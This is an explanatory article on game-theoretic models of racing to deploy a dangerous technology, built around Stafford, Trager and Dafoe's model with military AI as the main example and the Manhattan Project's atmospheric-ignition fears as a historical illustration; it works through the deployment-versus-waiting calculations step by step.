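# When to deploy a dangerous technology in a race, if even its most advanced version is risky

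## The choice between deploying now and waiting

States and firms sometimes race to be first with a technology that could harm all of them if it went wrong. The winner gains a large advantage. Early deployment is dangerous because nobody yet understands the technology well. Waiting brings knowledge that makes deployment safer, but gives the rival time to win. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have built several models of this choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models it for rival states, with military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as the main case.

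In these models, deploying a technology means building some version of it and using it to try to win, which Stafford and colleagues call "implementing". A state might mass-produce a new kind of autonomous drone and threaten a rival with it, or attack another state's banks with a new cyberweapon.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Stafford and colleagues begin with a meeting in the summer of 1942, when a small group of physicists gathered at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss designing a nuclear bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could start nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction sustained itself, it would spread around the planet and destroy complex life. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to Michigan to discuss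 the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure the air would not ignite, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, feared Hitler's scientists were working on a bomb too, and decided to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk. In July 1945 the project carried out the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico.

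Accounts differ on how much doubt remained by then. Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists worried about a catastrophe right up to the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected that story. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe says that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in 1942 and that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke are a little more cautious. They write that Bethe's estimates were reassuring, but that the physicists could not strictly rule ignition out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The odds that Compton supposedly accepted come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan gives them as slightly less than one in three million and Nautilus as under three in a million, and Bethe said that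 Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. The episode is therefore weak evidence that scientists knowingly risked the planet, but it still illustrates well the choice they would have faced had the danger been real.

Waiting can bring better evidence about a risk, as research on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere shows. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote a report which concluded that heated air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion reaction with a purpose-built accelerator and found it less likely than the report had assumed. Teller recalled in *Making sure that an even greater explosion would not be set off* that the later work raised the assurance from "one in a million" to something like one in many trillions. Meanwhile, thermonuclear weapons were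 expected to release up to a thousand times the energy of the earlier fission bombs, which reduced the estimated margin of safety and made the measurements more urgent.

A racer acts on what it believes about its rival, and that belief can be badly wrong. For most of the war, the leaders of the Manhattan Project firmly believed they were racing Germany. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a history from the US Department of Energy, reports that the German programme never came close to a usable weapon, and that the Allies could confirm this only towards the end of the war.

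### Safety against performance

At any given level of knowledge, a more powerful version of a technology is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this trade-off between safety and performance with President Eisenhower, who authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. The commanders could then respond even if they lost contact with Washington, but Eisenhower knew that the order also made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) treats the trade-off as a question of how racers divide their investment between capability and safety, and also uses the wartime race to build the atomic bomb as an example.

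As a racer learns more, it can get the same power at less risk, or more power at the same risk. Stafford and colleagues cite a 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war, in which Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that the riskiest time comes immediately after a new capability appears, during what they called a "break-in period".

A racer can therefore deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Teller recalled that the bomb designers took the second option, using a simplified design because they did not fully trust the calculations behind the best one. They worried that the bomb might not work, rather than that it might work too well, but the reasoning is similar.

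### Disasters that harm every racer

Economists call the harm that a decision imposes on other people an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. In a technology race, the externality is the shared disaster, which ends the race and harms every racer, whoever caused it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes the general pattern as private benefits and broadly distributed risks.

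Cyberweapons are a small example of harm that spreads across borders. The US government developed some for its own use, but criminals stole them, and people around the world, including Americans, became less safe. By contrast, the harm from the US military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War fell on the country that had chosen to hurry. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil.

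For AI in particular, Stafford and colleagues describe several routes to a shared disaster:

- A system that analyses intelligence could malfunction, conclude wrongly that an attack is imminent and recommend striking first.
- Terrorists or another state could steal an AI cyberweapon, since whoever copies the code has the weapon.
- A system that works exactly as intended could still be dangerous. If one state could find all of its rival's nuclear launchers, the rival might fire them in a crisis while it still had them.

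If an accident would harm every racer, the one that deploys bears only part of the harm, so it may accept a risk that the racers together would refuse. The shared harm also gives a cautious racer a reason to deploy early if it expects its rival to be reckless, because winning would stop the rival from deploying. That reason disappears if an accident would hurt only the racer that caused it.

### The risk of one attempt and the risk of the whole race

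An attempt to deploy may end in neither victory nor disaster. The new weapon may have a design flaw, the other side may have a good defence, or the threat may not intimidate them. The race then continues, and someone can try again. So the chance that a single attempt causes a disaster is different from the overall disaster risk, which is Stafford and colleagues' term for the chance that the race ever ends in one.

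A short calculation connects the two. Suppose that a racer keeps deploying the same version until it either wins or causes a disaster. Each attempt causes a disaster with probability δ (delta), fails harmlessly with probability σ (sigma) and wins with the remaining probability, 1 − δ − σ. The first attempt contributes δ to the overall risk. A second attempt takes place only if the first failed harmlessly, so it contributes σδ. The third contributes σ²δ, and so on:

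δ + σδ + σ²δ + … = δ / (1 − σ)

If each attempt carries a 5% risk of disaster (δ = 0.05) and σ = 0.5, the terms are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. They add up to a 10% chance that the race ends in disaster.

The overall risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. If δ stays at 0.05 but the version is so weak that it fails harmlessly nine times in ten, the racer has to try so often that the overall risk is 0.05 / 0.1, or 50%. The risk is the same if two racers take turns with versions that have the same δ and σ, since a disaster would hit both of them.

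The formula assumes that nothing changes between attempts. In a real race, the racers keep learning, so δ may fall from one attempt to the next, which would make the overall risk lower than the formula gives.

### How much a racer minds losing

Whether a racer accepts such a risk depends on how bad losing would be. Stafford and colleagues call this enmity, or e. They assign a harm of 0 to winning, 1 to a disaster, and e, between 0 and 1, to a rival's victory. They suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would hardly sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

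The upper limit on e rests on the substantial assumption that a racer would rather lose than suffer the disaster, however much it hates its rival. Compton seems to have had this preference even when the rival was Nazi Germany. Buck quoted him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Given the doubts about her article, the quotation is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of what he thought. Someone who held that view could still approve the test if he thought the chance of disaster was small enough.

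An invented example shows how enmity, e, can change the decision. Suppose a racer could deploy now with a 10% overall risk of disaster, would otherwise be certain to win, and has a rival that would make no attempt in the meantime. The expected loss from deploying is 0.10. Suppose the racer could instead wait for a perfectly safe version, but the rival would have a 30% chance of getting there first. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3e, so waiting is better as long as e is below one third. That loss is only 0.03 against a fairly friendly rival (e = 0.1), but 0.24 against a bitter enemy (e = 0.8), in which case the racer does better to take the 10% risk.

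### Predicting what both racers will do

In practice the rival is making the same calculation, so each racer's best choice depends on the other's. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Stafford and colleagues use a stricter version, the Markov-perfect equilibrium.

A strategy can depend only on the current state of the race, meaning how much each racer knows now. This allows "deploy when behind, hold back when level" but rules out "hold back for as long as the rival has always held back", which depends on the past.

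The other condition is that the strategy must be the racer's best choice in every state, including states the race may never reach. This rules out empty threats. Suppose a leader threatens to deploy its most dangerous version if the laggard, the racer with less knowledge, ever catches up. If the leader would prefer to be careful once that happened, the threat cannot be part of a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

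Stafford and colleagues chose this concept to study material factors, namely the benefits and harms of each outcome and the odds of reaching it. The restriction is common in work on arms races, but it leaves out the effects of memory. Rivals who deal with each other for decades may show restraint because they expect retaliation or have come to trust each other. Stafford and colleagues list other kinds of equilibrium as a subject for future research.

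### What earlier race models left out

Economists have long studied patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, and political scientists have studied arms races. In much of the patent literature, the social loss is the money that the losers spend on research. These models include no disaster that harms winner and loser alike, and firms in them cannot choose between a risky version now and a safer one later. According to Stafford and colleagues, most strategic models of arms races do not track how the two sides' strength builds up over time. Other economists have weighed the advantage of moving first against the value of waiting to learn, but their models mostly leave out a shared disaster.

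Much of the later work depends on two questions. One is whether the technology becomes safe by the end of the wait. In the main version of Stafford and colleagues' model, a racer that has fully mastered the technology can no longer cause a disaster, but some technologies may never become that safe. Suppose that, in the invented example above, the version available at the end of the wait still carries a 4% overall risk of disaster, whichever racer deploys it. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.3e, and the level of enmity at which the racer stops waiting falls from one third to about 0.21.

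Helping a laggard catch up can lower or raise the risk of disaster. With more knowledge, the laggard can reach the same level of power at less risk, and it has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners. But a laggard that is far enough behind may not race at all, and helping it then adds a second racer that could cause a disaster.

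## A three-level model of a deployment race

Stafford and colleagues model the choice between deploying and waiting as a game with two racers, three levels of knowledge and a few probabilities, which is small enough to simulate in a short program. Their November 2022 draft is labelled "preliminary" and seems never to have been published in a journal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, still list it as a working paper.

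### One period of the race

At any moment each racer has a knowledge level, K, of 1, 2 or 3. Knowledge here means understanding of the technology, but Stafford and colleagues think that skilled engineers, computer hardware and training data affect a race in much the same way. The race proceeds in periods, and each period has five steps:

1. Both racers see both knowledge levels.
2. Each racer picks a capability level, C, from 0 up to its own knowledge level, without seeing the rival's choice. Picking 0 means waiting.
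3. The racer with the higher capability level gets the first shot. If both pick the same level above 0, a coin toss decides who goes first.
4. The shot wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. A win or a disaster ends the race. After a harmless failure the other racer takes its shot, if it chose to deploy.
5. If the race is still going, each racer below level 3 moves up one level with probability α (alpha), independently of the other. Nobody ever moves down.

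"First shot" means that a more powerful weapon can settle the contest before a weaker one does any damage. The racers still choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other's choice. Stafford and colleagues expect similar results without the first-shot rule, because a win today would still prevent the loser from causing a disaster in a later period.

### What one shot can lead to

The chance of disaster depends on how far a racer stays below the limit of its knowledge. Deploying at the limit (full deployment) carries a risk of δ0, and deploying one level below it (partial deployment) carries a smaller risk of δ1. The chance of a harmless failure depends only on the capability level, and falls from σ1 at level 1 to σ2 at level 2. The remaining probability is the chance of winning.

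Stafford and colleagues set δ1 = 0.05, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and α = 0.25 in their charts of how safety improvements affect the race, and let δ0 vary. With δ0 = 0.25, the possible shots look like this:

| Knowledge | Capability | Disaster | Harmless failure | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (full) | δ0 = 25% | σ1 = 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 (partial) | δ1 = 5% | σ1 = 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 2 (full) | δ0 = 25% | σ2 = 5% | 70% |
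| 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two racers that deploy at capability level 1 may use different designs. A racer with more knowledge builds a more sophisticated version that is equally powerful but less dangerous. Both versions fail harmlessly half the time, so the extra knowledge raises the chance of winning by as much as it lowers the chance of disaster.

The order in which racers deploy can matter as much as the risk of each deployment. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and both deploy. If the leader deploys fully, it always goes first, and the laggard gets a turn only in the 5% of cases in which the leader fails harmlessly. The chance of a disaster in that period is 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 26%. If the leader deploys partially, its own risk falls to 5%, but both racers are now at capability level 1 and a coin toss decides the order. The laggard then gets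 a turn 75% of the time, and the chance of a disaster in that period is still 22.5%. Partial deployment cuts the leader's own risk by 20 percentage points but the total risk by only about 4, because it gives a reckless rival more opportunities to deploy.

### Payoffs and restrictions

The winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both racers receive −1. If the race never ends, each receives −q. A win in the fiftieth period is worth as much as a win in the first, so the only disadvantage of waiting is that the rival may win in the meantime.

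Stafford and colleagues require q to lie between 0 and e, so an endless stalemate is worse than winning and better than losing. The exact value of q hardly matters, because both racers eventually reach level 3 if nothing else ends the race. A stalemate could then last forever only if they refused to use a technology that was certain to work.

Enmity must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues used the same idea in a 2016 race model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their parameter e as comparing a disaster with a rival's victory. Their model also allows e to equal 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

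The upper limit on e matters because a racer that saw no difference between defeat and disaster would care only about its chance of winning, and the danger of a shared disaster would no longer restrain it. Suppose a racer at level 1 is sure to lose if it waits. Its expected loss is e if it waits and δ0 + σ1e if it makes one attempt, since an attempt risks a disaster and the racer still loses after a harmless failure. With e = 0.3 and the values in the table, the expected loss is 0.30 from waiting and 0.40 from trying, so the racer holds back even though waiting means certain defeat. At e = 1, the expected loss would be 1 from waiting and only 0.75 from trying, so the racer would try.

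Two further restrictions keep the trade-off between safety and performance meaningful:

- σ1 + δ0 < 1. Without this, a racer at level 1 would have no chance of winning by deploying, and the laggard would have no decision to make.
- σ1 − σ2 > δ0 − δ1. Moving from partial to full deployment at level 2 must reduce harmless failures by more than it adds disasters. Otherwise the more powerful version would be more dangerous and no more likely to win, and nobody would choose it.

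These restrictions can limit a parameter to a narrow range. In a different chart, Stafford and colleagues use δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 0.75, so σ1 must lie between 0.85 and 0.89.

### Why the baseline race is safe once anyone reaches level 3

The most important assumption in the baseline model is that a racer at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster and its shot cannot fail (last row of the table).

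We can solve the model by backward induction, starting at the end of the race and working backwards. If exactly one racer has reached level 3, it can deploy at that capability level, which the laggard cannot match. The leader then gets the first shot and wins, receiving a payoff of 0, the best available. Deploying at a lower capability level could let the laggard shoot first, so the leader has no reason to do it. The laggard receives −e whatever it does.

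Now suppose both racers are at level 3. If only one deploys at level 3, the other is certain to lose. If neither does, either could switch to level 3 and be certain to win. So both deploy at level 3, a coin toss picks the winner, and each racer's expected payoff is −e/2.

No disaster can happen in either case. All the disaster risk therefore comes from attempts before anyone reaches level 3. If both racers wait until then, one wins and no disaster occurs. This safety makes waiting attractive even to fairly hostile rivals.

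Waiting favors the leader, though. When the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and neither deploys, the leader reaches level 3 in a given period with probability α. The laggard catches up in that period with probability α(1 − α), since it must advance while the leader does not. With α = 0.25, the leader has a 57% chance of reaching level 3 before the laggard catches up. In the other 43% of cases, the two become tied, and each then wins half the time. The laggard's chance of winning just by waiting is therefore about 21%.

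Full deployment carries the same risk, δ0, at levels 1 and 2, but no risk at level 3. Stafford and colleagues also study a version in which full deployment at level 3 is as dangerous as at levels 1 and 2, so waiting can no longer remove the risk.

### One decision in a tie

With the end of the race solved, the next state to consider is a tie at level 2. Each racer can wait, deploy partially or deploy fully.

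If both wait, one of them eventually reaches level 3 and wins without a disaster. The racers are in identical positions, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2. This holds for any α, because slower progress delays the result without changing the odds.

Suppose that one racer instead makes a single partial deployment while its rival waits, and goes back to waiting if the attempt fails. There are three possible results:

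- It wins, with probability 1 − δ1 − σ1, and receives 0.
- It causes a disaster, with probability δ1, and receives −1.
- It fails harmlessly, with probability σ1, and is back to waiting, which is worth −e/2.

Its expected payoff is −δ1 − σ1e/2. Deploying is better than waiting if

−δ1 − σ1e/2 > −e/2

Adding e/2 + δ1 to both sides and then doubling them gives

e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1

The quantity 1 − σ1 is the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the race. Stafford and colleagues call it low-tech performance when they hold the disaster risks fixed. A racer that waits still wins half the time, so it expects to lose e/2. Deploying at level 1 avoids that loss if it ends the race, but causes a disaster with probability δ1.

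With δ1 = 0.05 and σ1 = 0.5, the racer deploys if e exceeds 0.2. At e = 0.1, the loss is 0.05 from waiting and 0.075 from one attempt, so the racer waits. At e = 0.3, the losses are 0.15 and 0.125, so it deploys. At e = 0.6, they are 0.30 and 0.20, and the temptation to deploy is much stronger.

The rate of progress affects how much a racer gains from repeated attempts, although it does not appear in the condition. At e = 0.3 and α = 0.25, a racer that keeps deploying partially until the race ends or someone reaches level 3 lowers its expected loss from 0.15 to about 0.12. If progress is extremely slow, the racer can keep trying until it wins or causes a disaster, and its expected loss approaches δ1/(1 − σ1), or 0.10.

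The same reasoning gives a condition for full deployment, e(1 − σ2) > 2δ0. With δ0 = 0.25 and e = 0.3, the left side is 0.285 and the right side is 0.5, so a racer whose rival is waiting would not deploy fully. Mutual waiting in a tie is an equilibrium only if neither kind of deployment would make a racer better off. The threshold 2δ1 also appears in Proposition 2, Stafford and colleagues' result about laggards that catch up, where it separates races with no disaster risk from the rest.

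### When both racers reason the same way

If one racer gains by deploying partially, so does its rival. Suppose that each keeps to one choice until the race ends or someone reaches level 3. With e = 0.3 and the other values as before, a racer's expected loss is:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys partially |
|---|---|---|
| **Racer waits** | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **Racer deploys partially** | 0.12 | 0.22 |

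Deploying is better in both columns, but both racers do worse when both deploy (0.22) than when both wait (0.15). This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

The added loss comes from disasters. When both deploy partially, a period ends in disaster with probability δ1 + σ1δ1, or 7.5%, since the second shot happens only if the first fails harmlessly. The tie continues into the next period only if both shots fail harmlessly and neither racer advances, which happens with probability σ1²(1 − α)², or about 14%. The overall disaster risk is therefore 0.075 / (1 − 0.14), or about 8.7%, compared with zero if both had waited.

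Partial deployment by both racers is an equilibrium at these values. If one racer deploys partially, the other would raise its own expected loss from 0.22 to 0.26 by switching to full deployment for one period, or to 0.28 by waiting for one period.

However, full deployment by both racers is also an equilibrium. Each then expects to lose 0.37, and the overall disaster risk is about 26%. Both would prefer the safer equilibrium, but a racer that became more careful on its own would raise its expected loss to about 0.47, because its rival would always get the first chance.

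### Strategies and the choice of equilibrium

A strategy in this game must give a capability level for every state of the race. Everyone deploys fully once somebody has reached level 3, so only the earlier states distinguish one strategy from another. Stafford and colleagues write a strategy as three numbers, (leading, lagging, tied):

- The leading number is what a racer at level 2 does when its rival is at level 1. It can be 0, 1 or 2.
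- The lagging number is what a racer at level 1 does when its rival is at level 2. It can be 0 or 1.
- The tied number is what a racer does when both are at level 2. It can be 0, 1 or 2.

In (0, 0, 1), for example, neither racer deploys while one is ahead, and both deploy partially if the laggard catches up. In (2, 1, 2), both racers always deploy fully. The numbers are capability levels, so a 1 means partial deployment for a leader but full deployment for a laggard. There is no number for a tie at level 1, because a race that begins with a gap never reaches one.

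There are only 18 such strategies, so a program can check them all. Knowledge never falls, so the program can first work out the payoffs in a tie at level 2, then use them to work out the payoffs in the gap. A strategy is an equilibrium if, when both racers follow it, neither can gain in any state by choosing a different capability level for one period.

When several strategies pass this test, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest overall disaster risk from the racers' starting position. They want to know how dangerous a race can be in the best case, and they accept that real rivals may fail to coordinate on the safer outcome. Their figures are therefore better read as a lower limit than as a forecast. Which strategy they report matters most when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because racers may then hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same. In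 the tie above, the disaster risk is 8.7% in the best case and 26% in the alternative.

Even that lower limit applies only to symmetric Markov-perfect equilibria in pure strategies. In a symmetric equilibrium, both racers follow the same rule, although a leader and a laggard may act differently under it. Pure strategies are those in which racers do not choose at random.

The last restriction rules out some safer outcomes. In the same tie, suppose both racers agree to wait, and if either deploys even once, both will deploy fully from then on. The threat is believable because full deployment by both is an equilibrium. A racer that broke the agreement with one partial deployment would expect to lose about 0.19, compared with 0.15 if it kept waiting. The agreement would therefore hold, and the tie would carry no disaster risk. But the agreement depends on each racer remembering what its rival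 did, so it cannot be a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

### Disasters that hurt only the racer that causes them

Stafford and colleagues report that their two main results also hold in a variant with private risks, in which a failed deployment harms only the racer responsible. Preventing a rival's accident is then no longer a reason to deploy early, but each racer is still worse off if it loses. Each side's attempt to win threatens the other with defeat, which can push both into gambles they would have agreed to avoid.

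The condition for deploying in a tie shows why the change may be small. It assumes that the rival waits, so preventing a rival's accident plays no part in it. If a racer still loses 1 from its own accident, it faces the same condition, e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1, whether or not the accident would also hurt the rival.

### What the model leaves out

Racers in this model cannot speed up their research. Each advances with the same fixed probability whether it is ahead or behind, and research costs nothing. Stafford and colleagues made these choices to focus on deployment. If research were expensive, a state might deploy a dangerous version just to end a race it could no longer afford. They expect this to be rare and find it hard to name a historical case in which research alone cost more than a state could sustain. Producing weapons and maintaining armies have been heavier burdens.

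A fixed α also means that racers learn nothing from their own attempts, so the parameters of a level-2 deployment are the same after ten failures as after none. In reality, the makers of a weapon that failed harmlessly in use would probably learn something from the failure, and perhaps the rival would too.

The model assumes that both racers always know exactly how far each has progressed. A real government has to estimate its rival's progress and can be badly wrong, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project were about Germany. A racer that wrongly believed it was behind would follow the part of its strategy meant for the laggard when it should follow the part meant for the leader.

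The race ends only with a successful deployment or a disaster. A laggard may decline to deploy, but it never drops out, and it keeps some chance of catching up until the leader reaches level 3. If the race instead ended once one side was far enough ahead, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting near the point where the laggard was about to give up, because a little extra progress would matter most there.

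## What changes when the final level is risky

In the baseline model, waiting until level 3 removes all risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues also study a version in which full deployment is as dangerous at level 3 as at earlier levels. Reaching level 3 still helps a racer, because the most powerful version available at that level is more likely to win than anything available earlier.

The paper reports that the results are "largely similar". Overall disaster risk still rises and then falls as full deployment becomes more dangerous, and a large gap between the racers can still be the most dangerous state or the safest, depending on enmity and low-tech performance. The main text covers this version in a single paragraph without figures, and the details are in a supplemental appendix.

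Those findings compare one kind of race with another. They don't show how much more dangerous a risky final level makes the whole race, or how much it weakens the case for waiting. The worked example below answers both questions for one set of invented numbers, which do not come from Stafford and colleagues.

### Two racers at level 3

Extending the baseline rules to level 3 requires two new parameters: δ2, the risk of deploying two levels below one's knowledge, and σ3, the chance that a version at capability level 3 fails harmlessly.

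A risky final level also gives racers real choices in every state that involves level 3. This raises the number of symmetric pure strategies from 18 to 6,912, which is still few enough for a computer to check them all.

Let δ0 = 0.15, δ1 = 0.03, δ2 = 0.01, σ1 = 0.8, σ2 = 0.5 and σ3 = 0.2. Two racers at level 3 have three versions to choose from. The last column gives the overall disaster risk, δ / (1 − σ), if both keep deploying the same version until the race ends.

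| Capability | Disaster | Harmless failure | Win | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (full) | 15% | 20% | 65% | 18.75% |
| 2 (partial) | 3% | 50% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 19% | 5% |

If the final level were safe, every figure in the last column would be zero. When it is risky, the racers can reduce the risk by holding back, but only up to a point. The weakest version carries a third of the middle version's risk per attempt, but it takes five attempts on average to end the race instead of two, so the overall risk falls only from 6% to 5%.

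Both racers would be better off if they agreed on partial deployment. Each would then have a 47% chance of winning, a 47% chance of losing, and a 6% chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.06 + 0.47e.

Now suppose that one of them switches to full deployment for a single period. Its version is more powerful, so it gets the first shot. That shot causes a disaster with probability 0.15 and fails harmlessly with probability 0.2. After a harmless failure, the rival takes its shot with the partial version, and if that fails too, both go back to partial deployment. The expected loss from switching is

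0.15 + 0.2 × [0.03 + 0.47e + 0.5 × (0.06 + 0.47e)] = 0.162 + 0.141e

The switch raises the racer's chance of winning from 47% to about 70% and cuts its chance of losing from 47% to 14%, but it raises the chance of disaster from 6% to 16%. It pays if

0.162 + 0.141e < 0.06 + 0.47e

which means that e must exceed 0.102 / 0.329, or about 0.31. At e = 0.2, the racer expects to lose 0.154 if it keeps to partial deployment and 0.190 if it switches, so it holds back. At e = 0.4, the losses are 0.248 and 0.218, and it switches.

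Mutual partial deployment is no longer an equilibrium once enmity (e) passes 0.31. Mutual full deployment is an equilibrium whenever e is above about 0.045, so rivals could settle on either in the wide range between these values. At e = 0.6, each racer expects to lose 0.43 when both deploy fully, and would lose only 0.34 if both held back. But a racer that held back alone for one period would lose 0.59, because its rival would always shoot first.

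### Reaching level 3 first

The first racer to reach a risky final level gets the first chance to deploy the best version, but may still fail or cause a disaster.

Suppose the leader is at level 3, the laggard is at level 2, e = 0.6, and the chance of advancing in each period is again α = 0.25. In equilibrium both deploy fully. The leader's deployment wins 65% of the time and causes a disaster 15% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the laggard deploys its own best version, which has a 35% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster. If that also fails harmlessly, the race continues and the laggard may catch up.

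A risky final level raises the leader's expected loss from zero to about 0.25. The laggard's rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, since it was going to lose anyway. The expected payoff of a tie at level 3 also falls, from −0.30 to about −0.43.

Two racers that wait at level 2 each expect to lose about 0.44, averaged over who reaches the final level first. Their race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, even though neither deployed anything before one had learned everything there was to learn.

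### How the danger reaches back to earlier decisions

Racers at level 2 can foresee all this. Let r be the overall disaster risk if both wait until somebody reaches level 3 and then continue from there. The two are in identical positions, so each expects to lose

w = r + (1 − r)e/2

A racer that makes one partial deployment and then goes back to waiting expects to lose δ1 + σ1w. Waiting is at least as good if w(1 − σ1) ≤ δ1, or

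r + (1 − r)e/2 ≤ δ1 / (1 − σ1)

When r = 0, this becomes the baseline condition, e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1. Any danger at the end of the race adds to the left side and makes the condition harder to meet.

In the example, the right side is 0.03 / 0.2, or 0.15. With a safe final level, mutual waiting therefore holds for enmity e up to 0.30. With a risky final level, r is at least 0.05 as long as somebody eventually deploys, because at least one in twenty of the attempts that end the race end it with a disaster, whichever version the racers use. The limit on enmity then falls to 0.21 or lower.

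Rivals may both wait even if the final level carries some risk. Mutual waiting holds for r below about 3% at e = 0.25, and below about 10% at e = 0.1. So fairly friendly rivals may wait for a technology that will still be quite dangerous when they get it.

More hostile rivals face a different problem. These are a racer's expected losses at e = 0.6 when both are at level 2 and the rival is waiting:

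| | Safe final level | Risky final level |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| **Deploy partially once** | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| **Deploy fully once** | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A risky final level makes deployment more tempting. It also makes full deployment slightly better than partial deployment, which is the best choice when the final level is safe. Full deployment is more likely to end the race before the racer has to face the dangers of level 3.

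The next table gives the overall disaster risk for racers that start tied at level 2. Like Stafford and colleagues, we choose the equilibrium with the lowest risk. We also assume that an endless stalemate is bad enough that somebody will eventually deploy.

| Enmity | Safe final level | Risky final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% (both wait) | 7% (both wait, then deploy partially) |
| 0.25 | 0% (both wait) | 12% (both deploy partially at once) |
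| 0.6 | 26% (both deploy fully at once) | 29% (both deploy fully at once) |

A risky final level hardly affects the most hostile pair, because they deploy so early that only about 13% of their races reach level 3. It affects the pair at e = 0.25 most. When the final level was safe, they had a reason to wait, and their race carried no risk. Now they start deploying at level 2, and most of their 12% risk comes from those early attempts.

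This may help explain why the results are "largely similar" even though the assumption looks so important. High enmity leads to reckless deployment under either assumption, and a racer that knows more can still reach a given capability at less risk.

One part of the baseline result does depend on the final level being safe. In Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 2, there is a range of races with no disaster risk. If every deployment is dangerous, that range disappears unless the racers never deploy. One of their explanations for restraint in a close race also depends on a safe final level, because each side holds back in the hope of being first to reach a technology that is both safe and effective. If no such technology is coming, closely matched rivals can still prefer the less dangerous version, but they have less to gain from waiting.

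### When never deploying is an equilibrium

The harm of an endless stalemate, q, hardly matters when the final level is safe, but when that level is risky, racers may prefer a stalemate to deploying.

Suppose both racers are at level 3 and neither ever deploys, so each loses q from the stalemate. If one starts deploying, it will eventually either win or cause a disaster, because its rival never tries to win. Enmity therefore does not affect its decision, and it should choose the version with the lowest overall risk, which in the example is capability level 1, at 5%. If q is at most 0.05, the racer does no better by deploying, and permanent abstention is an equilibrium. At q = 0.1, it would rather take the 5% risk than accept the stalemate, so permanent abstention is no longer an equilibrium.

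If racers abstain at level 3, they also have more reason to abstain earlier, when the technology is more dangerous relative to its power. At q = 0.04, a racer in a tie at level 2 expects to lose 0.04 if nobody ever deploys and 0.062 if it makes one partial attempt. Never deploying is then an equilibrium in every state, and if racers follow it, the race never ends in disaster.

A race can be safer when its final level is risky than when it is safe. At e = 0.6 with a safe final level, the overall disaster risk is 26%, even in the best equilibrium. Someone is bound to win, and each racer badly wants to stop the other from winning, so both deploy early. If the final level is risky and q = 0.04, there is an equilibrium in which nobody wins and nobody causes a disaster.

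The racers may fail to reach it, because full deployment by both is still an equilibrium at those values, with an expected loss more than ten times higher. The lowest-risk figure is also very sensitive to q. If q rises from 0.04 to 0.06, abstention is no longer an equilibrium, and the lowest overall risk jumps from zero to 29%.

A racer with a low q and a high e fears defeat much more than it desires victory. It may want the technology mainly to keep its rival from getting it first, and would be content if neither side used it. A state that expects the technology to give it lasting dominance would have a higher q, because a stalemate would deny it the dominance it wanted.

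Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, such as civilian casualties or accidental escalation in a crisis. It is hard to tell whether these states were abstaining or waiting, because the two strategies look the same from the outside until the technology matures. Some experts and officials expected automated weapons to eventually make fewer errors than humans, and a state that shared this view could have been holding back only until then.

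The case for never deploying also depends on the model's assumption that waiting carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize models of technological risk in which halting development is safe. They argue that if a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger by bringing solutions sooner. In a race, thieves might copy a weapon that its owner had built but never used, or a crisis might lead a government to use it.

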